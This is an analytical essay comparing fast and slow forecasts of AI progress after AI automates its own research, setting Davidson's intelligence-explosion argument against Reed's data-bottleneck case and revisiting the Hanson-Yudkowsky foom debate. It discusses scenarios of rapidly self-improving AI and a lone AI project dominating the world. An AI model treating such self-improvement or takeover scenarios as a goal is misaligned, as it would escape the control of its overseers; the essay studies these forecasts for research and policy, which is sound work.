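# Finding and Comparing the Cruxes Behind Fast and Slow Forecasts of AI Progress

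## The disagreement and what a crux is

AI companies now use AI systems to do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems. If the trend continues, AI will eventually do all of that research. Researchers disagree about what happens then. Some expect a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from doing research about as well as people to far surpassing any human in nearly every field within months or a few years. Others expect feedback-bound progress, in which AI keeps improving but only as fast as results come back from the real world.

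Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, expects fast AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out Davidson's case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI keeps improving AI software, with little growth in computing hardware. Davidson thinks this would produce many years' worth of progress in about one year, and guesses that AI would then learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a further year.

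Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects the slow version. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields, because AI has to practise on real problems and the companies lack the data for that.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives rough timelines for both views. On the fast view, AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research. On the slow view, it might take five years, 20 years or longer. Reed, who expects small frictions to delay the process by several years, seems to be near the short end of the slow range. The two camps disagree about how much real-world data AI needs before it becomes good at things. Neither rules out superintelligence, and both accept that some experiments can't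 be sped up. For example, finding out which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years.

### Learning from experience

Empirical learning means gaining knowledge or skill from observation, experiment or practice, rather than by reasoning over what one already knows. Reed's example is the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes around twelve hours to play. Reed therefore plays rarely and spends the weeks between games planning every round with strategy threads open. Within about five minutes of starting, the game no longer follows the plan.

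Davidson does not deny that AI will need experience of this kind. Davidson expects it to need real-world data for most jobs, but not much, and expects companies to get hold of it fast. How much it needs depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner requires to reach a given level of skill. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* offers this as one definition of intelligence itself. A teenager learns to drive in something like 20 hours of practice, Transformer notes, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed for its cars. (The teenager also turns up with sixteen or so years of seeing, moving about and riding in the back seat, so the comparison is rougher than it looks.)

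Current AI systems do badly on this measure. Whether they will continue to do so depends partly on the distinction, often blurred, between a learning algorithm and a trained model. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into skill, and a trained model is the result. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. The resulting network is no use at Go, but running the same procedure on Go from scratch produces a network that masters Go.

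When sceptics point out that AI systems generalise badly from one field to another, Davidson replies that this objection is about trained models. Davidson expects the data centre to produce a better learning algorithm, which could then learn law or accountancy from modest amounts of data. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre, human or artificial, could tell a good general learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

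### The debate of 2008 and its return

In late 2008, long before any system could settle the question, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an earlier form of it. In a long series of blog posts, they argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

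Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools in private, repeatedly using the better tools to improve the set again, until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had seen early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and had a skilled team working on this. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

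Hanson thought the same of AI. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is all the small modular ones. Hanson thought AI lacked content, so he liked Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He believed that intelligence lay in the ability to learn and came mostly from architecture, and that good architecture came from deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind would still need data, but so little that a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large store of electronic text and other data, could supply it.

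Yudkowsky thought the jump could take as little as a week, though his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson thought past trends suggested that world economic growth would speed up sometime in the next century, becoming a hundred or a thousand times faster over several years. But he did not accept that one project alone could cause such a jump in weeks.

Toward the end, Hanson reduced the dispute to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly anyone can find architectural insights. Suppose there are twenty such insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought this was far too little for an AI to overpower the world. The world has something like 10^10 people, so the AI would have to outdo a single person by roughly that factor, which takes about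 33 doublings from a human starting point and more from a lower one. On the day Hanson posted this, Yudkowsky was puzzling over nearly the same question: how much of the AI problem compresses into large insights, and how much is unavoidable detail.

Finding a question that mattered to both of them helped Hanson and Yudkowsky surprisingly little, because neither had evidence that could move the other. Hanson asked for evidence of a dense run of powerful insights. Yudkowsky pointed to the human brain's many visible flaws, which a designer could correct. Hanson answered that you can notice a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

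The large language models that came later count somewhat against both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They inherit an enormous stock of human content, as Hanson said any AI would have to. But they absorb it from text through a general-purpose architecture, and Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. They are also neural networks, which Yudkowsky had been emphatic about not using.

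The question returned in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies turned to automating their own research and scenarios such as *AI 2027* made the fast version widely known. The debate now uses the terms "data" and "learning algorithm" for what were then called "content" and "architecture". Hanson mostly had in mind content that people already possessed and could share, whereas Reed makes the new claim that the relevant data for most jobs does not exist yet, and that only using AI in the economy will create it.

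Opinions have also started to change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that AI systems lack basic abilities to learn, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel shortened his forecast because he came to think that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, where the problem is well defined and the answer is easy to check.

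### What counts as a crux

A crux is a belief such that, if you changed your mind about it, you would change your mind about the main question. In an example from the forum LessWrong, two people disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One believes there are crocodiles in the water, the other believes there are none, and each would change their mind about swimming if they learned that the other was right about the crocodiles. The claim that there are crocodiles is therefore a double crux, a statement on which two people disagree and which is a crux for both. Once they have found it, they can look for crocodiles instead of arguing about swimming. "Double crux" is also the name of a method of conversation for finding such statements.

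Most points people make in an argument are supporting arguments rather than cruxes. Suppose the cautious swimmer adds that the water is cold. That counts against the swim, but the swimmer would still refuse to go in if the water were warm, because of the crocodiles.

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that people who rejected his ideas about AI often gave his lack of a PhD as their reason. Critics had said the same to Eric Drexler about molecular nanotechnology. Drexler spent six years writing up the technical details and earned the degree, but as far as Yudkowsky heard, the critics did not change their minds. The missing PhD was just a convenient reason to give when somebody asked for one.

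Hanson countered that there need not be a single true objection, since many factors can add up to an estimate. This seems right, including for forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of rapid takeoff at 70% rarely has one belief whose reversal would lower that estimate to zero. In practice, a crux is a belief whose reversal would change the estimate a lot.

One supporting argument in Reed's essay could easily be mistaken for a crux. Reed is unconvinced that the industry has a strong record of improving sample efficiency, but adds that even improvements of several orders of magnitude don't help where there is no relevant data. So by Reed's own account, proof that sample efficiency had improved greatly would not undermine most of the case.

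Other disagreements are about words. Hanson applied the term "total war" to plans for an AI that takes over the world. Yudkowsky objected that the project had not yet stabbed anyone, and Hanson replied that there was little point in arguing over English words while the situation was still unclear. The term "intelligence explosion" now causes similar trouble. Davidson uses it for what happens to AI research inside the data centre, and allows that skill at far-flung economic tasks may rise much more slowly in the meantime. Reed denies that an isolated data centre will produce superintelligence in every domain. Both statements could be true of the same year. Davidson and Reed actually disagree about how long the next stage takes, when AI has to learn the jobs outside AI research.

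People who agree on all the facts can still disagree because of their values. Two swimmers may accept the same one-in-a-million risk of a crocodile, and only one goes in. Yudkowsky wanted a future AI to act on what humanity would want on reflection, and saw this as an attempt to be fair. Hanson thought many people would see it as an act of war against them. Their disagreement is partly about how people would react and partly about what is fair, and we can't settle the question of fairness by measuring how fast AI learns.

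### Why look for the crux

Effort alone does not seem to close gaps of this kind. For the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, three forecasters who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject each gave a median estimate for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. They were forecasting when such AI would arrive, not how fast it would then improve.

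More evidence does not help either if it bears on a belief that is not a crux. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Patel lists this among the signs that AI is already speeding up AI progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked at Anthropic's chart and concluded that neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence was close. Narayanan expects that even when AI does every task anyone can specify, people will still have to do the hard-to-formalise work in between and remain the bottleneck. The share of tasks that AI handles is therefore not a crux for Narayanan, and higher figures from Anthropic would not bring Patel and Narayanan closer to agreement.

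For Davidson and Reed, a measure of how fast AI learns something unfamiliar would be more relevant. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests timing an AI on a video game it has never seen. Reed could fairly object that a video game is not a market, but they would then know that the test has to involve one. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, points out that the data that would settle these questions is held inside AI companies, and anyone who wants the companies to publish it needs to know what to ask for.

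Policy also depends on the answer. If Davidson is right, the decisive period of AI progress could take place inside a data centre before most of the economy has felt much effect, so rules about how companies use their own models internally matter a great deal. Reed thinks the growing attention to internal use may well be misplaced, and would like those who hold valuable real-world data to use the bargaining power it gives them.

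Some measures look sensible on both views. One is publishing figures on the pace of AI research, which would help show which view is right. Another may be Narayanan's suggestion that regulators concentrate on the fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI with no people involved. Restricting the loop would give up little if Reed is right about how little it can achieve alone, and would matter enormously if Davidson is right, so the speed of takeoff is not a crux for that kind of policy. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is increasingly sceptical that AI safety discussions should revolve around an intelligence explosion at all.

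A good first step in finding the crux between Davidson and Reed is to write out both arguments premise by premise, because it is hard to see which step the other side rejects when an argument is vague. The main question then splits into the importance of empirical learning (how much of what an AI needs can come only from new experience) and its tractability (how quickly and cheaply an AI could get that experience and learn from it). Extreme cases help to probe each half. Next, the people who disagree have to name their own cruxes, because outsiders tend to guess wrong about what would change someone's mind. They do this by talking to each other and by forecasting what they would believe if a question were resolved one way or the other. Comparing their answers shows where the two sides have named the same crux and where they have been arguing about different things. Examining the evidence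 comes last, because until the cruxes are clear, nobody knows which evidence bears on the disagreement.

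## Writing out each side's argument step by step

Writing out an argument means starting from its conclusion, asking what would have to be true for it to follow, and numbering the answers. The person making the argument should be able to accept each claim as written, including its hedges. This is easy to get wrong. A reader of Davidson's essay in the Forethought newsletter complained that Davidson kept writing what the intelligence explosion "will" do, when the argument only supports what an explosion would do if there were one. Davidson argues that a shortage of data wouldn't stop an explosion, but leaves open whether something else would, such as a shortage of computing power. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that an explosion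 had become moderately more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

### Davidson's argument

Davidson expects three phases. During scaling, companies go on building bigger models and training them on more data until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion then takes place inside a data centre, and AI becomes far better at AI research while its skill at distant jobs may lag. During broad deployment, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about each one. The phases would overlap in practice. Here is the argument as a chain, where an (E) marks the claims that depend on how much AI has to learn from experience, or on how easily it can get that experience:

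1. AI will come to match people at AI research, though a shortage of suitable data could delay this a lot. (E)
2. From then on, AI software may improve faster and faster on roughly the same hardware.
3. If it does, shortages of data will slow the process down without stopping the acceleration. (E)
4. By the end, AI will have ways of learning that need about as little data as a person needs, or less. (E)
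5. These ways of learning will work on real jobs, even though AI developed them mostly on digital tasks. (E)
6. Companies will be able to collect the real-world data that AI still needs within months. (E)
7. So AI will learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion.

Davidson sorts data shortages into three kinds, following the AI policy commentator Herbie Bradley. In a shortage of quantity, a company needs more of what it already has, such as more text like Wikipedia's. In a shortage of quality, it needs better examples of the same skills, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. In a shortage of coverage, its data doesn't show a skill at all. For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but nothing that shows how anyone builds one. Reed also credits Bradley, for an earlier version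 of the sceptical argument, so these categories should suit both sides.

Davidson concedes the most about claim 1. Too little data and poor-quality data already reduce what companies gain by training bigger models on text, and gaps in what the data covers may turn out to be a bigger problem. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but very little data that shows research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. If skills learned this way transfer poorly to other tasks, companies may have to create data for most of what AI researchers do, perhaps by recording their screens. Up to this point in the argument, a sceptic who thinks data will hold up the automation of AI research can agree with Davidson.

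### Why a shortage of data would not stop the explosion

Davidson's essay for Forethought answers four objections, three of which bear on claim 3. One is that AI progress has always depended on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue. Davidson replies that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. Researchers need to run many experiments to make that progress, but they can reuse the same data.

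Another objection is that companies now improve the quality of their data largely by extracting what people already know, which will no longer work once AI is better than the best people. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Davidson calls the level of the best people the human-quality ceiling and expects progress to become harder above it, because AI will have to construct better examples than any that exist. It might do this by thinking for a long time about each example, or by setting itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Human experts already do something similar when they write practice tasks that they can mark but couldn't complete themselves.

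Davidson seems to have come up with the third objection while looking for problems with the argument. It starts from AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. With both together, it might have ten times the research labour. Davidson assumes that labour accounts for about half of research progress and computing for the rest, so software would progress about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2) and AI overall about twice as fast.

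AI at that point would be fast, numerous and extremely well read, but still bad at learning from little data. Davidson notes that current language models train on five or six orders of magnitude more text than a person ever processes. AI's skill at research would rest on millions of posts explaining the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and billions of lines of human code. If it then invented something better than the transformer, there would be no tutorials or forum answers about the new technique, so AI would understand it less well than the old one. It could fall back below human level as a result. Davidson calls this effect the paradigm tax.

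Davidson thinks that having AI write up its invention and training the next model on the write-up would help less than one would expect. Today's models learned the transformer from seeing the idea at work in a huge number of different contexts rather than from the original paper, and AI would have to produce a similarly varied body of text about each new technique. That is possible but expensive, and models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people. A company could avoid the cost by not using the new technique, but then it would also give up the benefit. Either way, the tax slows progress. It goes away once AI can master a new technique without a large human record of it.

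Davidson gives the same reply to the quality objection and the paradigm tax. Both make every step harder by about the same amount, so they don't affect whether each step is faster than the one before. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months, and the step from there to superintelligence one month. If a shortage of data makes everything take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if these data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but doesn't support this judgement with a calculation.

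### Testing the constant handicap

Claim 3 seems to depend on the handicap staying constant, which isn't obvious. The first replacement for the transformer would probably still share a lot with the human record, such as programming languages and mathematics, but its successors might share less and less. Checking could also become harder, because human experts can tell whether AI is setting itself sensible problems only while they understand those problems, and at some stage they won't.

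Progress would keep accelerating even if the handicap grew, as long as it grew more slowly than the steps would otherwise shrink. In Davidson's example, the second step would take a quarter as long as the first without the handicap. The handicap would therefore have to rise from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 6 before the second step took as long as the first, which seems like a lot.

But Davidson made up the four months and the one month for illustration, and the real margin may be much thinner. It depends on what researchers call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If hardware stays fixed and AI's research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so the doublings speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. If r were 2, each doubling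 would take about 29% less time than the one before, and a handicap could grow by about 40% per doubling before it cancelled the acceleration. If r were 1.2, each doubling would take only 11% less time, and a handicap that grew by about 12% per doubling would cancel the acceleration.

Nobody knows r well. One set of estimates, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, falls below 1 after allowing for the computing power that experiments require. In the data essay, Davidson raised a similar worry about algorithms that only help in very large training runs. If progress would be half as fast with training runs of a fixed size, r would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Davidson counts this as a shortage of computing power and so sets it aside. In November, Davidson (2026) returned to the question in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against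 a software intelligence explosion?* and guessed that the effect was small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress. Davidson also asked the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

The best reply on Davidson's behalf is that the handicap may well shrink. The paradigm tax exists because AI learns badly from small amounts of data, and better learning is one of the things the explosion would produce. AI would eventually learn new techniques much better than people do, since it could read everything about a technique and practise it across thousands of copies at once. Davidson also considers a version of the quality ceiling in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the best human level. In that case the difficulty is already part of the current trend, and it would disappear above the ceiling. (Davidson leans towards the less convenient version,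 in which the difficulty arrives all at once.)

I would worry more about quality than about the paradigm tax. AI can check a proof or a program far above human level, but nobody has a quick check for research taste. The newsletter reader who complained about "will" made a related point. Research taste has to keep up with a moving frontier, so perhaps AI progress can't accelerate at all until AI learns about as efficiently as people. Davidson's notes give a partial answer. At parity, people would still do the parts of research for which there is little data, and without people AI would manage by checking constantly and thinking a great deal. That explains how AI could reach parity while still learning badly, but not why progress would speed up from there.

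### From the data centre to other jobs

The last and best-known objection is that AI needs millions of worked examples to learn a job, so collecting enough for every job would take years or decades. Davidson agrees that this is true of today's methods. Under claim 4, though, AI companies will have switched to new methods that need no more examples than a person does.

Davidson describes several ways AI could learn this efficiently. The most direct is a better procedure for training from scratch, but Davidson seems unsure that this would be enough, because it is unclear how much more efficient language model training has become over time. A model can also learn from what it has just read or done without any new training, which already takes far less data. Davidson expects this ability to improve enormously if models can build up ideas internally without having to put every thought into words.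 Models could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data. If all this fails, AI researchers could search for entirely new approaches in parallel. Davidson expects some combination of these methods to work, because human brains show that efficient learning is possible.

Claim 5 is central to the case. Besides AlphaZero, Davidson cites the transformer as evidence that learning algorithms transfer better than trained models. Researchers developed it for text, but it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, and the same brain can now do string theory, even though evolution did not select for this kind of transfer. AI companies could select for it deliberately by developing a way of learning on mathematics and coding, trying it on *World of Warcraft* or an obscure government IT system, testing it on a few real jobs, and keeping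 whatever transfers.

Transformers work in many fields, but Davidson's argument also needs efficient learning to transfer between fields, and a transformer still needs a vast number of images to learn about images. Humans are better evidence because they do learn from little data in many fields, so the argument rests mostly on this one example. It is a very good example, because people learn to drive, to read and to do accounts, and evolution prepared them for none of these.

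That leaves claim 6. Davidson calculates that if everyone cooperated, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, giving AI about 300 years of experience of that job within four months (1,000 people times four months is 333 years). Some skills are specific to one role, and AI would have to learn those by shadowing the one person who has them, like an apprentice.

Davidson is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data. A company's private data often protects it from competitors, and AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. An AI company could offer more for the data than the customer ever expected to earn from it. Davidson shows how this might fail, using a sandwich industry of three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's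 profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the firm that held out takes $4 because its product is now the scarce one. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with, so no pair of firms wants to go first. Even if all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less, when it could have had $4 by holding out.

Davidson puts more trust in exclusive deals, in which an AI learns from one company's data and works only for that company. These are slower, because nobody pools data across firms, and they could still fail if staff resist or the company doesn't trust the supplier. Davidson thinks competition will overcome these obstacles, because once one firm has adopted AI, the rest of its industry will find it hard to hold out. "The market economy will find a way," Davidson told Transformer. This may be right, but it is a claim about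 how businesses behave, and technical progress in AI doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Reed's argument

Reed numbered the steps of the opposing case, which saves some work. All of them rest on empirical learning:

1. AI can't get good at most things without practice. (E)
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things. (E)
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist. (E)
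4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fix it either. Automated researchers won't be able to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some data only comes out of dealings with a real market. (E)
5. So the data for superintelligence in most fields outside coding will only become available as people use AI throughout the economy. (E)

Reed concludes that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI that improved itself against a set of tests would appear to approach superintelligence, but it would mostly be getting better at the tests.

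Reed supports step 1 by pointing out how uneven AI's abilities are. AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law, and it kept losing at tic-tac-toe. Reed also cites Mechanize, a start-up that builds practice environments for AI companies. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Reed accepts that practice in one area may help in others more than this implies, but would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now. I give that last point little weight because AI companies keep many of their results private.

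Steps 2 and 3 depend on the difference between a description of a task and a record of someone doing it. Reed calls step 2 partly a guess. Programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text is commentary and advice. Claude can write persuasively about the card game Dominion, for example, but its training rewarded it for advice that looks good, whether or not it wins games. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of on games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks that most jobs are in this position now.

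In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue independently agrees with step 3 that much of what AI would need to know sits inside organisations or in people's heads, and that nobody ever wrote it down. But willdepue is much more optimistic, concluding that existing methods could automate most valuable work if companies collected the data. willdepue estimates that companies already spend about $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers and will spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

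Step 3 also conflicts with Davidson less than it seems to. Davidson claims that efficient learning reduces how much data companies must collect, and so how long the collecting takes, not that it can replace data nobody has. A system that needs ten hours of practice and one that needs ten thousand both need some data, but that difference accounts for most of the gap between a fast takeoff and a slow one.

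The part of step 4 about judging success draws on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that the automatic graders accepted. If graders are this unreliable in programming, where checking is relatively easy, it is understandable that Reed doubts AI in a data centre could tell whether it was getting better at politics.

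Reed extends the doubt to learning algorithms, which might let AI learn each job within moments of encountering it instead of knowing about every job in advance. Developing such an algorithm would take varied real problems, and Reed points out that evolution had them. Davidson uses the same example for the opposite purpose, noting how little our ancestors' hunting resembles string theory, while Reed stresses that the hunting was real. Both observations are correct, which suggests that a learner needs some real problems to develop on, but that these needn't closely resemble the ones it will meet later. Davidson's AI companies would have a few real jobs to test on, whereas Reed pictures a data centre with none, so their positions are probably closer than they appear in the essays.

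The argument about markets is more ambitious. Reed calls it Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge that prices bring together from millions of people. Whether a new product is any good depends on choices its buyers haven't made yet. No simulator, however intelligent, could contain this information, because it doesn't exist until people start buying. Reed calls the argument speculative and admits to not being entirely sure of understanding it well.

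I think the Hayekian argument is right that a data centre can't produce certainty about markets, but the same limit applies to human companies, which also launch products without knowing what buyers will do. To beat them, an AI would only have to guess better than they do or recover faster from its mistakes. The argument doesn't rule out an AI that does this well enough to be the best businessperson in the world.

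If all five of Reed's steps are true, AI has to go out into the economy to become superintelligent in most fields, but the argument also lacks a step showing that this takes a long time. Reed calls the process laborious, painful and expensive, and says that it has to happen in serial time, meaning that some of it can't be done in parallel. But the only estimate is the delay of several years that Reed gave later, in the interview with Transformer. Someone who accepts all five steps could still believe in a rapid takeoff if they expect companies to adopt AI very quickly.

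### Testing whether recorded work supplies the missing data

Davidson's example of 1,000 recorded workers directly challenges step 3. Reed complains that AI companies have descriptions of work but no records of people doing it, and a head camera produces such a record. If recording is enough, the data is missing only because nobody has made the recordings yet.

Some companies have started collecting recordings of people at work. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against this, and accounts conflict on whether the recordings trained any model. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes factory workers in India whose employers ask them to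 wear cameras to help train robots. The start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers to film themselves, and told Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, that three leading AI companies are among its customers. These cases show that companies can collect such recordings, at least from people with little power to refuse, but they don't establish whether AI can learn whole jobs from them.

In a note to the essay, Reed grants that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, and that "this may well be what happens". But Reed argues that the explosion would then go only as fast as the company could get involved in the real economy. In the interview with Transformer, Reed imagined that every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and helped the AI when it got stuck. Reed suspects that the company would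 need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning how to use the data would take longer still. Transformer adds that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods, but this is a weak objection to Davidson, who expects to use better methods.

Another limitation is that the 300 years of recordings consist of 1,000 four-month periods, so none would show both a decision and a result that takes a year to appear. This would limit what an AI could learn about running a pension fund or a war. Davidson could reply that the cameras would record different people at the beginning, middle and end of long projects, and that company archives go back much further. One of willdepue's proposals is to persuade important companies to stop deleting their old records. This would help, though the AI would still have to piece together causes and effects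 from different projects. Reed, drawing on Bradley, adds that as AI takes over some tasks, the remaining tasks change, so the recordings go out of date.

The best reply for Reed, though, comes from Davidson. Recordings of people at work are by definition no better than the human-quality ceiling. Above it, as Davidson says of AI research, there is nothing to copy, and AI has to construct better examples and check them. In AI research it can do the checking in the data centre, but to manage a company better than any person has, it will often have to try an approach and see whether it works. Recordings could therefore be enough to support Davidson's conclusion, that AI learns to do most jobs, without refuting Reed's conclusion about superintelligence in every field.

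Some of the costs might fall if AI could learn on the job. A commenter on willdepue's essay suggests models that keep learning inside a customer's business, from data that never leaves it. This would address companies' reluctance to share data and let AI surpass its human colleagues. But learning this way requires deployment, which Reed said AI would need, so its pace depends on how fast businesses adopt AI.

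### Where the chains meet

The table below puts the links side by side. An essay sometimes doesn't address a link because of when it was published. Reed's essay came out in May 2026, and Reed made the same argument when recording it as a podcast in August. Davidson's essay came out in September, and Davidson defended the same view on the Forethought podcast in November.

| Link | Where Davidson and Reed stand |
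| --- | --- |
| Trained models transfer poorly from one field to another. | Agreement. |
| AI companies lack the data for most jobs today. | Agreement. |
| A shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research. | Agreement. Reed said so in the interview with Transformer and takes automation for granted in the essay. |
| AI progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if data were no problem. | Davidson thinks it could go either way. Reed mentions other people's doubts and is otherwise silent. |
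| Data problems slow every step of the explosion by about the same factor. | Davidson's claim. Reed is silent on the factor, but expects a delay of several years where Davidson expects at most about a doubling. |
| AI in a data centre can develop a learner as efficient as a person, and can tell that it works. | Disagreement, mainly about how many real problems this takes. |
| Synthetic data and simulations can replace much of the practice. | Disagreement. |
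| Some information doesn't exist until a market produces it. | Reed's claim. Davidson is silent. |
| Companies could record enough human work within months. | Disagreement. |
| Businesses will let AI companies use their data. | Davidson expects so, under pressure from competitors. Reed urges them to use their bargaining power and is silent on whether they will refuse. |
| Jobs change as AI takes over parts of them, so recordings go out of date. | Reed's claim, in a note. Davidson is silent. |
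| AI can surpass people at a job after learning only from recordings of people. | Reed would deny it. Davidson denies the equivalent for AI research and is silent about other jobs. |

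## Splitting the question into importance and tractability

Davidson and Reed would both say that AI will need data from the real world, but they would still disagree by years about when AI will be good at most jobs. Whether AI will need this data is too coarse a question, because a yes could mean anything from two experiments to two thousand, with a wait of anywhere from an afternoon to a decade for each result.

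We can think of learning from experience as a series of rounds in which AI decides what to try, tries it and learns from the result. We can then ask how many rounds AI needs, how long each one takes, whether some can run in parallel, whether simulations can replace some, and whether a more intelligent AI would need fewer.

### A simple model

The following formula is only an illustration, and so are the numbers:

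T = n(c/s + d)

T is the total time a project takes, and n is the number of rounds that must happen in sequence. In each round, c is the time a human team spends thinking, s is how many times faster AI does that thinking, and d is the wait for results. The table starts from a project with 100 rounds, each with 20 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting.

| Case | Total time | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
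| Human team | 3,000 days | 1 |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 1,020 days | about 3 |
| AI thinks 1,000 times faster | 1,002 days | about 3 |
| 100 times faster, and needs only 10 rounds | 102 days | about 29 |
| 100 times faster, and waits only 1 day per round | 120 days | 25 |

Faster thinking soon stops helping, because even instant thinking would leave 1,000 days of waiting. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Once AI thinks much faster than people, disputes about the pace of progress are therefore mostly about n and d.

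The same arithmetic applies to AI research, where much of the waiting is for experiments and training runs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin says Anthropic might replace all its staff with AI and find that research progress only doubles, or that it speeds up 10- or 20-fold. In the model, thinking faster can at most double the pace if researchers now spend half their time waiting for results, and can increase it at most 20-fold if they spend a twentieth of their time waiting.

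For a job that AI has to learn, a round might consist of recording people at work, training on the recordings and finding out what the AI still gets wrong. Davidson allows four months for recording and expects the whole process to take a year. If a round takes four months, three rounds fit in that year. Nine fit in a delay of three years, which would match Reed's "several years". Davidson and Reed may therefore disagree about whether AI needs three rounds or nine, which is a much narrower question than whether AI needs real-world data.

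### What determines the number of rounds and the wait

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gives some idea of real values. The companies connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to reduce the cost of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of chemical mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), once GPT-5 had access to the relevant literature and tools, it took three rounds and two months to beat the best previous cost by 40%. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that the whole project took six rounds and six months, although the reactions were meant to incubate for only 20 hours.

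So a round took about a month, though the reaction needed less than a day. Smith and colleagues don't break down the rest of the time, but they describe staff reformulating solutions, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improving the DNA template between rounds. Most of the wait seems to have been logistics, which a better-organised laboratory could reduce.

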